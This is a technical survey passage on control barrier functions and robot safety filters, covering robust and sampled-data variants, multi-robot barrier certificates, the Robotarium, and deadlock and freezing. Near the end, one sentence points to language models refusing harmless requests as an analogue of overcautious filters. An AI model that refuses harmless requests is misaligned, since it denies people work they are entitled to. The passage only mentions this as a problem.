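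To avoid this, Alan and colleagues let ε grow with distance from the boundary, as ε = ε₀·exp(λh). With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the added term lowers the permitted acceleration by about 3.2 m/s² at the boundary but by 0.06 m/s² when h is 10 metres. They tested nine settings, with three runs each. The table shows six of the settings, with distances in metres.

| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum of h | Measured minimum of h | Extra following distance |
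|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |

Five of the nine settings kept the required gap in every run, and the other four fell slightly short of it. Since the required gap is never less than 2 metres, at least 0.7 metres remained even in the worst run.

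The guarantee predicted the result poorly. The truck behaved almost identically on the road with the settings in the second and fourth rows, although their guarantees differ by nearly 200 metres. The last row has the strongest guarantee and the worst measured result. This can happen because the theorem allows for a disturbance of 4.5 m/s² at every moment, always in the harmful direction, whereas a late response causes a large error only while the command is changing. A larger λ also weakens the added term while h is still positive, so the truck starts braking later.

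Even a guarantee of −3.8 metres does not rule out a collision at standstill, where the required gap is only 2 metres. The evidence that the truck keeps its distance therefore comes from the road tests, which covered a single braking manoeuvre. The theorem shows which term to add to the filter and how ε trades safety against following distance.

### Sampling and delay

As with the tank, the proof assumes that the controller updates the input continuously. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) removes this assumption by adding a margin to the barrier condition to cover the error that can build up between updates.

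Suppose the controller updates every T seconds and holds the input fixed between updates, and dh/dt + γh can fall by at most M per second during that time. If the controller keeps dh/dt + γh at or above MT at each update, that quantity cannot become negative before the next update. The margin MT is proportional to T, so updating twice as often halves it. The guarantee also requires knowing a value of M that holds for every state the system can reach between updates.

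*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids derivatives by comparing h at one update with its predicted value at the next, again with a margin for what happens between updates. A designer can also leave the margin out and accept a slightly larger invariant set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that this set exists if the controller updates fast enough. For filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) redefines the invariant set using a manoeuvre whose input also changes only at the update times.

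An actuator delay causes a different error, because a command computed for the present state takes effect in a later one. A truck at 16 m/s travels 8 metres during a half-second delay. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) compensates with a predictor, which uses the model and the commands already sent to calculate the state in which the new command will take effect. The filter then applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. This requires a known delay and a model that stays accurate for the length of the delay.

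Alan and colleagues treated the delay as a disturbance, which requires neither but is pessimistic. If a controller suddenly commands braking at 4 m/s², even a very short delay produces a temporary error of 4 m/s². The input-to-state bound depends on the size of that error but not its duration.

### Errors in the estimated state

A robot that locates itself by camera has only an estimate of its position, so its filter checks the barrier condition at that estimate. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) develops robust CBFs for this case. A designer can construct them without knowing how large the error will be.

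The method treats an estimation error as a disturbance to the input. If the controller's output changes by at most L per unit change in the state, an estimation error of size e changes the input by at most Le. If the barrier condition includes a margin of c‖L_g h‖, the original safe set remains invariant as long as e is at most c/L. Larger errors enlarge the invariant set, as in the truck's case. The method also requires a controller without sudden jumps and, for a numerical guarantee, a bound on the error.

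In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tested several versions on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. Without a robust margin, the robot fell off the platform after 24 seconds. A fixed margin kept it safe but made it deviate from its planned path for 35.8 seconds. A margin that grew only near the boundary had worked in simulation but failed on the robot because it did not respond to changes in the uncertainty of the position estimate.

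The paper's version adjusts the margin 50 times a second. At each step it samples possible true states around the estimate, calculates how much the input would differ among them, and picks the margin that least enlarges the safe set. The robot stayed safe and deviated from its path for only 16.6 seconds. The guarantee is approximate because a finite sample can miss the worst case, and because the error bound was a 95% confidence region, which the true position can leave.

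### Dynamics left out of a simplified model

The racing car in the previous section used a barrier computed for a simplified model, which Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024) call a *reduced-order model* in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*. Input-to-state safety is another way to extend the guarantee to the full machine. It treats the difference between the motion commanded using the simplified model and the motion the machine performs as a disturbance, and it requires the extra assumption that this difference is bounded.

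Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, applied this to a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall. They modelled every joint as moving at exactly the commanded velocity. Kim criticised this model, the single integrator, as a test system, but Lee and colleagues used it to design the filter and then tested the filter on the full dynamics. In simulation, they made the robot 20% heavier than its controller was configured for and had its hands follow circles that passed through its own torso. An ordinary CBF prevented about half of the collisions at every gain they tried. The robust version with ε = 10 prevented all of them at gains up to 30. At higher gains, the commands became jittery and collisions returned. Larger values of ε also led to more collisions.

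The real robot weighed 102 kg, compared with 96 kg in the model. It balanced on one leg while the filter kept each hand within 62 centimetres of its shoulder. The barrier does not deal with balance, and the robot fell when Lee and colleagues removed the part of the controller that calculates the forces at the feet. They chose ε by tuning rather than deriving it from a measured bound on the tracking error, so the tests support the method but do not establish a numerical guarantee for this robot.

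### Adapting to changing conditions

A fixed margin has to cover the worst conditions a machine will ever meet, so it is too cautious most of the time. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the filter identify the current conditions while it runs. The filter stores many possible models and scores each by how well it predicted the last few movements. It then enforces the barrier condition for the best model, or for every model that scores nearly as well.

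In a test of the method, a small quadrotor flew past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. The bank held 250,000 combinations of wind force. With the method, h stayed at zero or above in all eight runs, but it became negative in six of eight runs when the same filter used a fixed model.

In a simulated course with reversing winds and an unknown payload, the vehicle reached the goal safely from all 26 starting points with the adaptive filter. With a filter built for the worst-case wind, it never reached the goal because the filter flew it out of the arena. Three other adaptive filters succeeded in 62 to 88% of runs, but their models did not include the payload's effect on the controls, so the comparison favours the new method. Every collision under those three filters came after no allowed input met the barrier conditions and the software reverted to the nominal command.

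The safety theorem for the new method also needs an allowed input at every step. In addition, the bank must contain a model whose prediction of h is no more optimistic than the true value, and the filter must enforce that model. In the quadrotor tests, the filter enforced only the best-fitting model, which may be too optimistic. A wider tolerance would retain more pessimistic models, but AL-Sunni and colleagues have no rule for choosing the tolerance during flight, other than enforcing the entire bank.

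## Many robots avoiding collisions without a central controller

The truck's filter controlled only the truck and took the motion of the vehicle ahead as given. When two robots approach each other, both can brake, so they can safely approach faster than if only one braked. This works only if each robot does its share of the braking. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) builds a safety filter for whole teams on this basis. Its *safety barrier certificates* are barrier constraints, one for each pair of robots, that the robots can enforce without a central computer.

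### The barrier for a pair of robots

Each robot moves in a plane as a double integrator, so its controller chooses an acceleration. Robot i has position p_i, velocity v_i and acceleration u_i, and it can accelerate or brake at up to a_i. For robots i and j, let Δp = p_i − p_j, Δv = v_i − v_j, and let d be the distance between them. That distance changes at the rate

w = Δp·Δv / d,

which is negative when the robots approach each other. The rest of the relative velocity only makes them circle around each other.

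If both robots brake fully, they get closer by another w²/(2(a_i + a_j)) before the approach stops. This is the stopping distance from the wall example, with the two robots' combined braking power in place of u_max. To keep a minimum distance D, approaching robots therefore need

d − w²/(2(a_i + a_j)) ≥ D.

Solving for the closing speed gives the barrier function

h_ij = √(2(a_i + a_j)(d − D)) + w.

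The square root is the fastest safe closing speed, and h_ij is how far the robots' actual closing speed is below it. Suppose two robots are 5 metres apart, must stay at least 1 metre apart, and can each brake at 1 m/s². They can safely close at up to √(2 × 2 × 4) = 4 m/s. If both brake fully from that speed, their combined braking of 2 m/s² stops them closing after 2 seconds and 4 metres, which leaves them 1 metre apart.

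### Splitting the constraint

The filter requires dh_ij/dt ≥ −γh_ij³ for a positive constant γ. Working out the derivative and multiplying by d turns this into

−Δp·(u_i − u_j) ≤ b_ij, where

b_ij = γh_ij³d + ‖Δv‖² − w² + (a_i + a_j)wd / √(2(a_i + a_j)(d − D)).

The term b_ij depends only on the current positions and velocities, so the constraint is linear in the two accelerations. A central computer could therefore put the constraints for all pairs into one quadratic program. But a team of 100 robots has 4,950 pairs, and every robot would depend on that computer.

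Wang and colleagues instead divide each constraint in proportion to braking power:

−Δp·u_i ≤ b_ij·a_i/(a_i + a_j) for robot i,
Δp·u_j ≤ b_ij·a_j/(a_i + a_j) for robot j.

Adding the two lines gives back the original constraint, so the pair is safe if each robot satisfies its own line. Each robot solves a program with only two unknowns, the components of its own acceleration. In the example with γ = 1, two robots closing head-on at 3 m/s must together brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, so each must brake at 0.25 m/s² or more. At 4 m/s, each must brake at its full 1 m/s². As long as h_ij is not negative, neither robot's share requires more than its own limit, so h_ij is a valid barrier for a single pair and not just a candidate.

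Fixed shares make the robots somewhat more cautious. A central program could make one robot brake more when the other's task is urgent, but with fixed shares both must brake, and the filters intervene earlier.

### What a robot must know about its neighbours

To compute its share, a robot needs its neighbour's relative position and velocity, which it can sense, and its neighbour's braking limit, which it usually can't. It doesn't need to know the neighbour's goal or next command. An earlier paper, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), showed that an estimate of the braking limit is enough if it is not too high. It used a slightly different split, which also requires the robot to know its own velocity. Each robot first assumes that its neighbours have the weakest brakes in the team, and raises the estimate only when it sees a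 neighbour accelerate harder.

The robots don't have to agree on γ either. If two robots use different values, they behave as if they shared a weighted average of the two. In simulation, a robot with a larger γ drove straight to its goal while the other robot went around it. The 2016 paper suggests using this to give some robots priority, like ambulances in traffic.

A robot can also ignore distant neighbours. If every robot has a top speed, beyond a certain distance h_ij is so large that no acceleration by either robot could violate the constraint. With a top speed of 3 m/s and the other numbers from the example, that distance is about 15 metres. Only a limited number of robots fit inside this radius at the minimum spacing, so each robot's program has a maximum size, however large the team becomes. Wang and colleagues measured the computing time per update on a laptop, using this neighbour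 rule in both versions.

| Robots | One central program | One robot's own program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 60 | 28.8 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 100 | 238.3 ms | 8.1 ms |

### When the constraints conflict

A robot with several neighbours may have no allowed acceleration that satisfies all its constraints at once, even if every pair of robots would be safe on its own.

Suppose a robot stands still in a narrow corridor while two others drive toward it from either side, each 5 metres away and moving at 3 m/s. The middle robot's two constraints require it to accelerate left and right at the same time, so its program has no solution. Splitting the constraints differently would not help, because even if the outer robots brake fully, they stop 1 metre apart with the third robot between them. Yet all three pairs start with h_ij ≥ 0, including the outer pair, which is 10 metres apart and closing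 at 6 m/s, exactly the limit for that distance. The set of states in which every pair is safe is therefore only a candidate safe set for the whole team.

Wang and colleagues handle this with an emergency brake. A robot whose program has no solution brakes as hard as it can until it stops, then waits until a solution exists again. For this to be safe, the robots need a stricter barrier, which ensures that they can all stop completely, not just stop approaching each other. It requires the circles enclosing each robot's braking path to stay at least D apart.

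According to the theorem, a robot using this method always remains safe. The supporting lemma shows that two robots stay apart if both start braking at the same moment. The proof does not separately treat the case where one robot brakes while the other continues under its own filter, so the guarantee is less complete than the theorem suggests.

The stricter barrier also interferes more. In a simulation of two robots passing each other, it overrode the nominal controllers for 5.4 seconds in total, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary barrier. A third version, which lets the program raise γ when a robot is too constrained, intervened for 2.9 seconds but does not guarantee that a solution exists.

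### Simulations and robot tests

The main simulation placed 20 robots evenly around a circle and sent each to the opposite side. Without a filter, they would all have collided in the middle. With the central program, the robots had cleared the middle by time step 1,000. With split constraints, they also crossed without collisions but moved much more slowly near each other. The final snapshot of that run is from time step 5,000.

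The physical tests used Khepera III robots, which are small and have two driven wheels. Eight of them swapped places in a confined area in about 15 seconds without colliding, although their nominal controllers ignored the other robots. In a second test, five robots drove in formation past fixed obstacles, and the formation bent where the filter steered robots off course. The 2016 paper had already tested unequal robots, with three Kheperas that could brake at 2 m/s² sharing a crossing with a larger robot that could brake at only 0.5 m/s². The large robot kept going while the Kheperas turned away, as intended, since the split assigns a Khepera 80% of the work of avoiding a collision in such a pair.

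These tests show that the method works on real wheeled robots even though the model simplifies how they move. But they were single demonstrations, so they are little evidence of how often the method would fail.

### The Robotarium

Much more experience comes from the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech where people anywhere can run their own programs on a team of small robots. It opened in 2017 and is free for research and teaching (Wilson and Egerstedt, 2023, *The Robotarium*). Its operators need to protect the robots from code that may be careless or malicious, without changing experiments more than necessary.

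*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes the original design. A user's program runs on the laboratory's server and requests a velocity for each robot. The server passes these velocities through a safety filter before sending them to the robots. The filter keeps every pair of robots at least a set distance apart and all robots inside the arena. The robots weigh 60 grams and drive at no more than 0.1 m/s, so treating them as single integrators introduces little error.

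Three outside groups ran early experiments. One, from the University of Illinois, tested a method for gathering robots in one place while a malicious robot tries to prevent it. The method treated robots as points and had no collision avoidance, so the group relied on the laboratory's filter. The malicious robot's commands went through the same filter, so it could still work against the task but could not ram the other robots.

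The Robotarium's server enforces the constraints on all robots together, so avoiding collisions doesn't depend on users cooperating. However, the robots lose the independence they would have if the computation were split among them. Pickem and colleagues calculated that splitting it would cut the time per update for 100 robots from 78 to 5.4 milliseconds.

Users can also get permission to run without the filter. The server first simulates their experiment 50 times with random errors in the robots' motion and measured positions, and estimates damage from the kinetic energy that the robots lose in collisions. If the expected damage is below the thresholds for the team and for each robot, the experiment may run unfiltered. The simulations provide only statistical evidence of safety, and the test permits minor collisions.

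Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) report in *The Robotarium* that over a year of automatic operation, 0.76% of 3,402 remote experiments (about 26) failed and needed a person to intervene. The figure covers the laboratory's software and hardware as a whole, so it is not a collision rate. In addition to proofs, the laboratory had a retractable net to keep flying robots from hitting walls or people if something went wrong, according to *Robotarium*, Georgia Tech's article about the new laboratory.

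### Robots that do not do their share

Without a common server, each robot's safety depends on its neighbours' behaviour. The table shows how much, using the example of two robots that start 5 metres apart and approach each other at the 4 m/s the filter permits. It assumes that one robot brakes at 1 m/s² directly away from the other. The last column gives their closing speed when they reach the 1-metre minimum.

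| What the other robot does | Closing speed that would be safe | Closing speed at the minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 1 m/s², as expected | 4.0 m/s | 0 |
| Brakes at only 0.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Keeps its velocity | 2.8 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| Accelerates toward the first at 1 m/s² | 0 | 4.0 m/s |

If the other robot keeps its velocity, the first robot can't solve the problem by swerving. Whichever direction it accelerates in, it will be within 0.8 metres of the other robot after 1.25 seconds.

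When one robot ignores its share of collision avoidance, the pairs that include it lose their guarantee. The other pairs keep theirs as long as each cooperating robot still has an acceleration that satisfies all its constraints. A robot that has to get out of the way may not have one, because its constraints with other neighbours may conflict.

If the other robots know which robot will not cooperate, they can allow for it. Wang and colleagues treat a moving obstacle as a robot with no control input, so the robot avoiding it does all the braking. This protects against an obstacle that keeps its velocity, but not against one that chases the robot. Treating every neighbour as an obstacle would remove the need for cooperation in ordinary encounters, but in the example it would cut the permitted closing speed from 4 to 2.8 m/s.

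A robot's weak brakes are harmless if its neighbours know its braking limit or underestimate it. The estimation rule from the 2016 paper keeps estimates low by basing them on accelerations that a neighbour has already achieved. The rule could still fail if the neighbour's brakes later wear out or the neighbour drives onto a slippery floor.

A robot that loses radio contact can still enforce its half of the constraint if it measures its neighbours' positions and velocities with its own sensors, but if it receives those measurements by radio, it can no longer compute the constraint. In a system like the Robotarium's, a robot that stops when it loses contact remains safe, because a stationary single integrator always satisfies its half of the constraint. Robots with inertia need the stricter barrier. Poor measurements are a milder form of the same problem. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under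 Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* proves a guarantee for this case that holds with a chosen probability.

### Learned barriers for large teams

The formula for h_ij works because the robots are double integrators. For drones and other machines with more complicated dynamics, researchers have trained neural networks to represent the barrier. Qin, Zhang and colleagues trained a barrier and a controller together in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021). Both take in a robot's own state and the states of however many neighbours it observes. The researchers describe the barrier as a contract that keeps the whole team safe if every robot meets the barrier's condition. They trained on 8 simulated robots and tested with up to 1,024.

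Training checks the barrier condition only on samples, and they say plainly that the method can't guarantee complete safety.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, extended the theory to teams of any size with a *graph control barrier function*. The graph connects each robot to the robots and obstacle points within its sensing radius. A neighbour's influence on the barrier fades smoothly to zero at that radius, so h doesn't jump when robots enter or leave range. If one such function satisfies the barrier condition for every possible neighbourhood, it proves safety whether the team has 8 robots or 1,000. The condition includes the neighbours' motion, so the proof again requires all the robots to use suitable controllers.

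Zhang and colleagues did not verify that their trained network meets this condition, and they say that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible. The network is therefore a candidate barrier supported by tests. They trained it on 8 robots and tested it with up to 1,024, averaging the results of 96 simulated runs for each setting. Their *safety rate* is the share of robots that never collide during a run. Qin and colleagues used the same term for the average share of time that robots are safe, which is easier to score well on. If every robot collides briefly and spends 1% of its time too close to something, the safety rate is 99% by Qin and colleagues' 2021 definition and zero by Zhang and colleagues' 2024 definition.

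In Zhang and colleagues' tests with more than 1,000 robots, over 80% of the robots avoided collisions. A rate of 80% would mean that about 200 of 1,024 robots collided at least once. Crowding explains some of the collisions, since the researchers had put up to 128 times as many robots into the same space. In other tests, they enlarged the space for larger teams, and over 98% of 1,024 robots reached their goals among 128 obstacles without a collision.

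Zhang and colleagues also tested the 2017 method, with its emergency brake, on simulated double integrators. Its safety rate was close to 100%, but many robots never reached their goals. They suspect that the remaining collisions came from the simulation's discrete time steps, which the 2017 proof does not cover. Another possible cause is that the barrier they give for this test is the ordinary one, while the 2017 theorem combines the emergency brake with the stricter barrier.

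Their physical tests were much smaller. Six small drones swapped places without a collision in 32 trials, and in 8 more with large fixed obstacles. In another test, a person carried an extra drone among them on an unpredictable path, and the others kept clear of it. This was their only physical test with a non-cooperating neighbour that moved unpredictably, and it had a single intruder that was no faster than the drones avoiding it.

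## A robot that stops before its goal: deadlock and excessive caution

When Zhang and colleagues tested the 2017 barrier method for robot teams, almost no robots collided, but many never reached their goals. A safety filter guarantees only that the robot stays out of the forbidden set. It chooses the allowed input closest to the nominal controller's output, and that input may be to stand still. A robot is in *deadlock* when it stays safe but stops before reaching its goal.

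### Stopping behind an obstacle

Suppose a robot moves in a plane with dx/dt = u, in metres and seconds. Its goal is the origin, and its nominal controller outputs u = −x, which points straight at the goal. A round obstacle of radius 1, centred at (2, 0), is in the way.

A robot that starts at (5, 0) drives along the axis, slows down near the obstacle and comes to rest against it at (3, 0). There the nominal controller outputs (−3, 0), but the barrier condition rules out any motion to the left. The closest allowed input is (0, 0), so the robot stays 3 metres from its goal, although it could drive around the obstacle on either side.

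Now suppose someone pushes the robot slightly sideways, so that it touches the obstacle at a small angle θ from the axis, measured at the obstacle's centre. The filter removes the part of the request that points into the obstacle and keeps the part that runs along the surface. This gives

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ.

A small angle therefore grows quickly. After a push of one centimetre, the robot takes about 2.9 seconds to slide around the obstacle until the straight line to the goal is clear. The point (3, 0) is a *saddle point*, which the robot approaches along one line and moves away from in other directions. Only robots that start exactly on the axis behind the obstacle get stuck.

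A flatter obstacle is worse. Let R be the radius of curvature of its face at (3, 0), which is the radius of the circle that fits the face most closely there. A small sideways offset y then changes at the rate

dy/dt = (3/R − 1)y.

The circle of radius 3 around the goal passes through (3, 0). If R is less than 3, the face curves more sharply than this circle, so sliding along the face brings the robot closer to the goal. The offset grows and the robot escapes. If R is greater than 3, the face is flatter than the circle, so sliding either way takes the robot farther from the goal. The nominal controller then shrinks the offset and brings the robot back to (3, 0).

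A round obstacle with R greater than 3 would cover the goal, so the table uses ellipses centred at (2, 0). They are all 2 metres thick and differ only in height.

| Height of ellipse | R at (3, 0) | Growth rate of a small offset, per second | Contact points that lead to (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | 2.0 | only (3, 0) itself |
| 3 m | 2.25 | 0.33 | only (3, 0) itself |
| 4 m | 4 | −0.25 | within 1.49 m of the axis |
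| 6 m | 9 | −0.67 | within 2.90 m of the axis |

A robot stuck behind the 4-metre ellipse would have to move about 1.5 metres along the face before the nominal controller took it around the end, so a one-centimetre push does not free it.

### Which stopping points a filter creates

An *equilibrium* is a state where the system stays put. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that barrier conditions can create equilibria away from the goal, some of which attract nearby states. The paper studied the quadratic program that treats safety as a hard requirement and progress as a soft one. This program measures progress with a *control Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, where some input can always decrease it.

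Their test for a trap compares curvatures. At a stopping point on the boundary, the gradients satisfy ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0. The point attracts nearby states if

H_V − cH_h > 0,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h. For a round face with V = ½‖x‖², this reduces to 1 − 3/R > 0, the same threshold as above. The condition as printed must hold in every direction, but only the direction along the face matters. In their own simulation it holds only in that direction. The obstacle there is round, with a radius of 1.5, but V rises six times as steeply sideways as it does along the line to the goal. This is enough to make a small round obstacle a trap, and even a robot that started well away from it, at (4, 4), never reached the goal.

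The same program can also stop a robot in open space. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) give the example dx/dt = x + u, in which the robot drifts away from the goal unless the controller acts. The robot can come to rest √(2/p) from the goal, where p is the penalty for slow progress. This distance is 1.4 metres for p = 1 and 14 centimetres for p = 100. Tan and Dimarogonas remove all such stops by having the program correct a nominal controller that already reaches the goal, instead of looking for the smallest input. The robot can still get stuck on an obstacle's boundary. With a round obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), this can happen at (0, 6) whatever the penalty.

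Changing the barrier function does not remove these boundary stops if the safe set stays the same, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) proved in *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability*. When the robot is at rest, dh/dt is zero. If the filter is holding it there, the barrier condition holds with equality, so α(h) is also zero and the robot must be on the boundary. On the boundary, the gradients of any two valid barrier functions for the same set point in the same direction, so both filters make the same correction. (The proof assumes that some input always satisfies the barrier condition with strict inequality.) The number and location of unwanted equilibria therefore depend on the safe set, the dynamics and the nominal controller, but not on h or α. For safety filters, whether an equilibrium is a trap is also the same across a broad class of barrier functions.

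*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts the equilibria for motion in a plane. If every equilibrium around a single bounded obstacle is either a trap or a saddle point, there is one more saddle point than traps, so the total is odd. The 4-metre ellipse fits this rule, with a trap at (3, 0) and saddle points at about (2.67, ±1.49).

Their examples also show that a robot can get stuck with nothing between it and the goal. In one, the safe set is a disc that contains the goal, but the nominal controller steers the robot towards the goal in a wide curve. At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, the controller outputs a velocity of (9, 3), which points straight out of the disc. The filter sets this velocity to zero and the robot stops, although it could drive to the goal in a straight line. Changing the nominal controller can sometimes remove such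 a trap. However, they constructed a hook-shaped obstacle that creates a trap for every stabilising linear nominal controller, though a nonlinear one might still avoid it.

A robot can also fail by circling forever. In one example, a sphere of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0, 0) and the nominal motion spirals toward the origin. One solution runs around a circle of radius 0.92 on the far side of the sphere. A real robot would not stay on this circle for long, because small errors would make it slide either to a stop at (3, 0, 0) or around the sphere.

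A safe set can even force a system's state to grow without bound. Suppose a vehicle with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u must keep v at or above p − 1. At p = 2 it has to move away from the origin at 1 m/s or faster, and the required speed rises as it gets farther away, so no safe controller can bring it back. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set with this effect.

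When the obstacle is bounded, a steep enough linear α prevents runaway motion by keeping trajectories bounded. In a plane, it also rules out endless circling, so every robot ends up either at the goal or at an unwanted equilibrium. If the only unwanted equilibrium is a saddle point, the robot reaches the goal from almost every starting point. However, these results assume unlimited inputs. For the braking vehicle, a steep α made the filter command more braking than the brakes could deliver.

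### Why smooth feedback cannot always reach the goal

Some of these stops are unavoidable for any smooth controller whose command depends only on the current state. Sontag illustrates this in *Stability and Stabilization* with a dog trying to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. The dog goes left from some positions and right from others. To reach the cat from every position, it would have to switch abruptly between left and right somewhere in between. A smooth controller cannot switch abruptly, so from some positions in between the dog does not reach the cat.

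The general result is a theorem by the mathematician John Milnor. If smooth feedback brings every state in a region of the plane to a single resting point, one can smoothly deform that region into the whole plane. A plane with an obstacle removed has a hole, so it can't be deformed this way.

Smooth feedback can at best bring the robot to the goal from almost every start, with the exceptions forming a set of zero area. *Navigation functions* achieve this. They are smooth functions with a single minimum at the goal, and the robot moves downhill on them. According to *Conformal Navigation Transformations with Application to Robot Navigation in Complex Workspaces* (2022), one exists for every bounded, connected space with a smooth boundary, but nobody has an efficient general way to construct it.

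Smooth feedback on position alone cannot bring the robot to its goal from every starting point. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) starts from a controller that repels the robot from a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (4, 0). The robot can get stuck at about (5.69, 0), without touching the obstacle. The paper solves this with *hybrid feedback*, which adds an internal variable that can switch, so the command no longer depends on position alone. A simple rule such as "go left if you are above the axis" would also free the robot, but a noisy position sensor could make it change direction repeatedly. The internal variable acts as memory, so the controller can choose a side and keep to it. However, the command jumps at each switch, so the barrier theorem, which assumes a continuous controller, applies only between switches.

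### Obstacles and robots that block together

Two overlapping obstacles can trap a robot that could get around either one alone. For example, two round obstacles of radius 1 with centres at (2, 0.9) and (2, −0.9) form a notch at about (2.44, 0). A robot that touches the far side of either obstacle within 1.31 metres of the axis slides into the notch and stays there, because each obstacle blocks the way around the other. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the theory to such corners and gives conditions for when an equilibrium exists and when it attracts nearby states.

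Robots can also block each other. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed robots that control their velocity directly and split each pair's barrier constraint equally. In the simplest case, two robots face each other on a line, each with its goal beyond the other. The paper proves that they always deadlock, even if one has a much more aggressive nominal controller. Once they reach the minimum distance, the constraint prevents each robot from moving toward the other, which is the only motion its nominal controller commands.

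If the two robots have equal gains, a small sideways error frees them. The position of one relative to the other behaves like a single robot behind a round obstacle whose radius is the minimum distance. The relative goal is always farther away than that radius, so by the curvature test the sideways error grows. Larger groups may not free themselves, because several neighbours can push on a robot from different sides. Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance between the pull toward a robot's goal and the pushes from the neighbours it is touching. In one of their experiments, three small Khepera robots stopped short of their goals and a person had to separate them.

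The 2022 analysis ignores limits on the robots' speed. Listing every possible deadlock is impractical for a large team. Grover, Liu and Sycara found in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (2019) that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. They designed decentralised controllers that provably lead two or three robots out of deadlock without collisions, and tested them in simulation and on real robots.

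Others have used simpler rules. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt's 2017 method adds small perturbations to the controllers. Grover and colleagues also review two earlier methods. In Jäger and Nebel's 2001 method, deadlocked robots plan alternative paths until they are free. In a 2007 paper, Duhaut and colleagues combined random moves with priorities. They also showed that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the overall situation.

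### Freezing and slowness

A robot in deadlock often has a safe path that its controller does not take. In the *freezing robot problem*, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named in 2010, the robot cannot prove that any path is safe, because people might move into any part of the free space.

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide and could walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s. The person's body extends 30 centimetres to each side, and the robot needs a gap of 60 centimetres to pass. After 0.4 seconds, the person could be blocking either side. A robot 4 metres away that drives at 1 m/s cannot pass in time, so a worst-case filter stops it. Pushing the robot sideways does not help, and a better path planner would also stop the robot if it used the same prediction.

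In reality, the person would probably step aside. Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's motion more accurately does not solve the problem, because people get through crowds by making room for each other. A robot that expects a person to move 60 centimetres aside can pass easily, but its safety then depends on the person's cooperation, just as a robot in a team depends on its neighbours to do their share of the braking.

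Excessive caution can also slow a robot without preventing it from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot that controls its velocity is driving toward a goal 10 centimetres from a wall. If α(h) = ah, where h is the robot's distance from the wall, the filter limits its speed to a times that distance. Starting 5 metres from the wall, the robot takes at least 3.9 seconds to reach the goal with a = 1 and 39 seconds with a = 0.1.

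Worst-case bounds can make a robot stop permanently instead of only slowing down. If the filter allows for a disturbance of 0.2 m/s toward the wall and a = 1, it keeps the robot at least 20 centimetres from the wall when no disturbance occurs. The goal is inside this margin, so the robot cannot reach it from any direction.

The robust filters described earlier caused similar problems. In tests by Daş and colleagues, a robot stayed off its planned path longer with a fixed margin than with an adaptive one. In tests by AL-Sunni and colleagues, the vehicle never reached its goal with the worst-case wind filter. A later section covers a similar problem in language models that refuse harmless requests.

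### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy for deadlock is a small sideways perturbation. It frees a robot from a saddle point, but not from a trap unless the push is large enough to carry the robot out of the entire region around the trap. The safety guarantee remains if the designer adds the perturbation to the nominal request, because the filter still checks the result, but it is lost if the designer adds the perturbation after the filter. Neither option guarantees that the robot will reach its goal, and Grover and colleagues point out that robots freed this way can deadlock again.

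Changing the objective can remove the points where the robot gets stuck. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada rotate the function V while the robot moves, so that near the obstacle the gradient of V never lines up with the gradient of h. In their simulations, the robots that had been stuck behind the obstacle reached the goal. Their theorem rules out boundary equilibria for a single convex obstacle when the inputs can push the state in every direction. However, the method adds another barrier condition to the quadratic program, and Tan and Dimarogonas object that Reis and colleagues only assume that the enlarged program has a solution. The method therefore loses the original program's guarantee that an allowed input exists. For several obstacles with complicated shapes, Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar map the robot's surroundings into a "ball world", where every obstacle becomes a moving sphere that avoids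 the robot.

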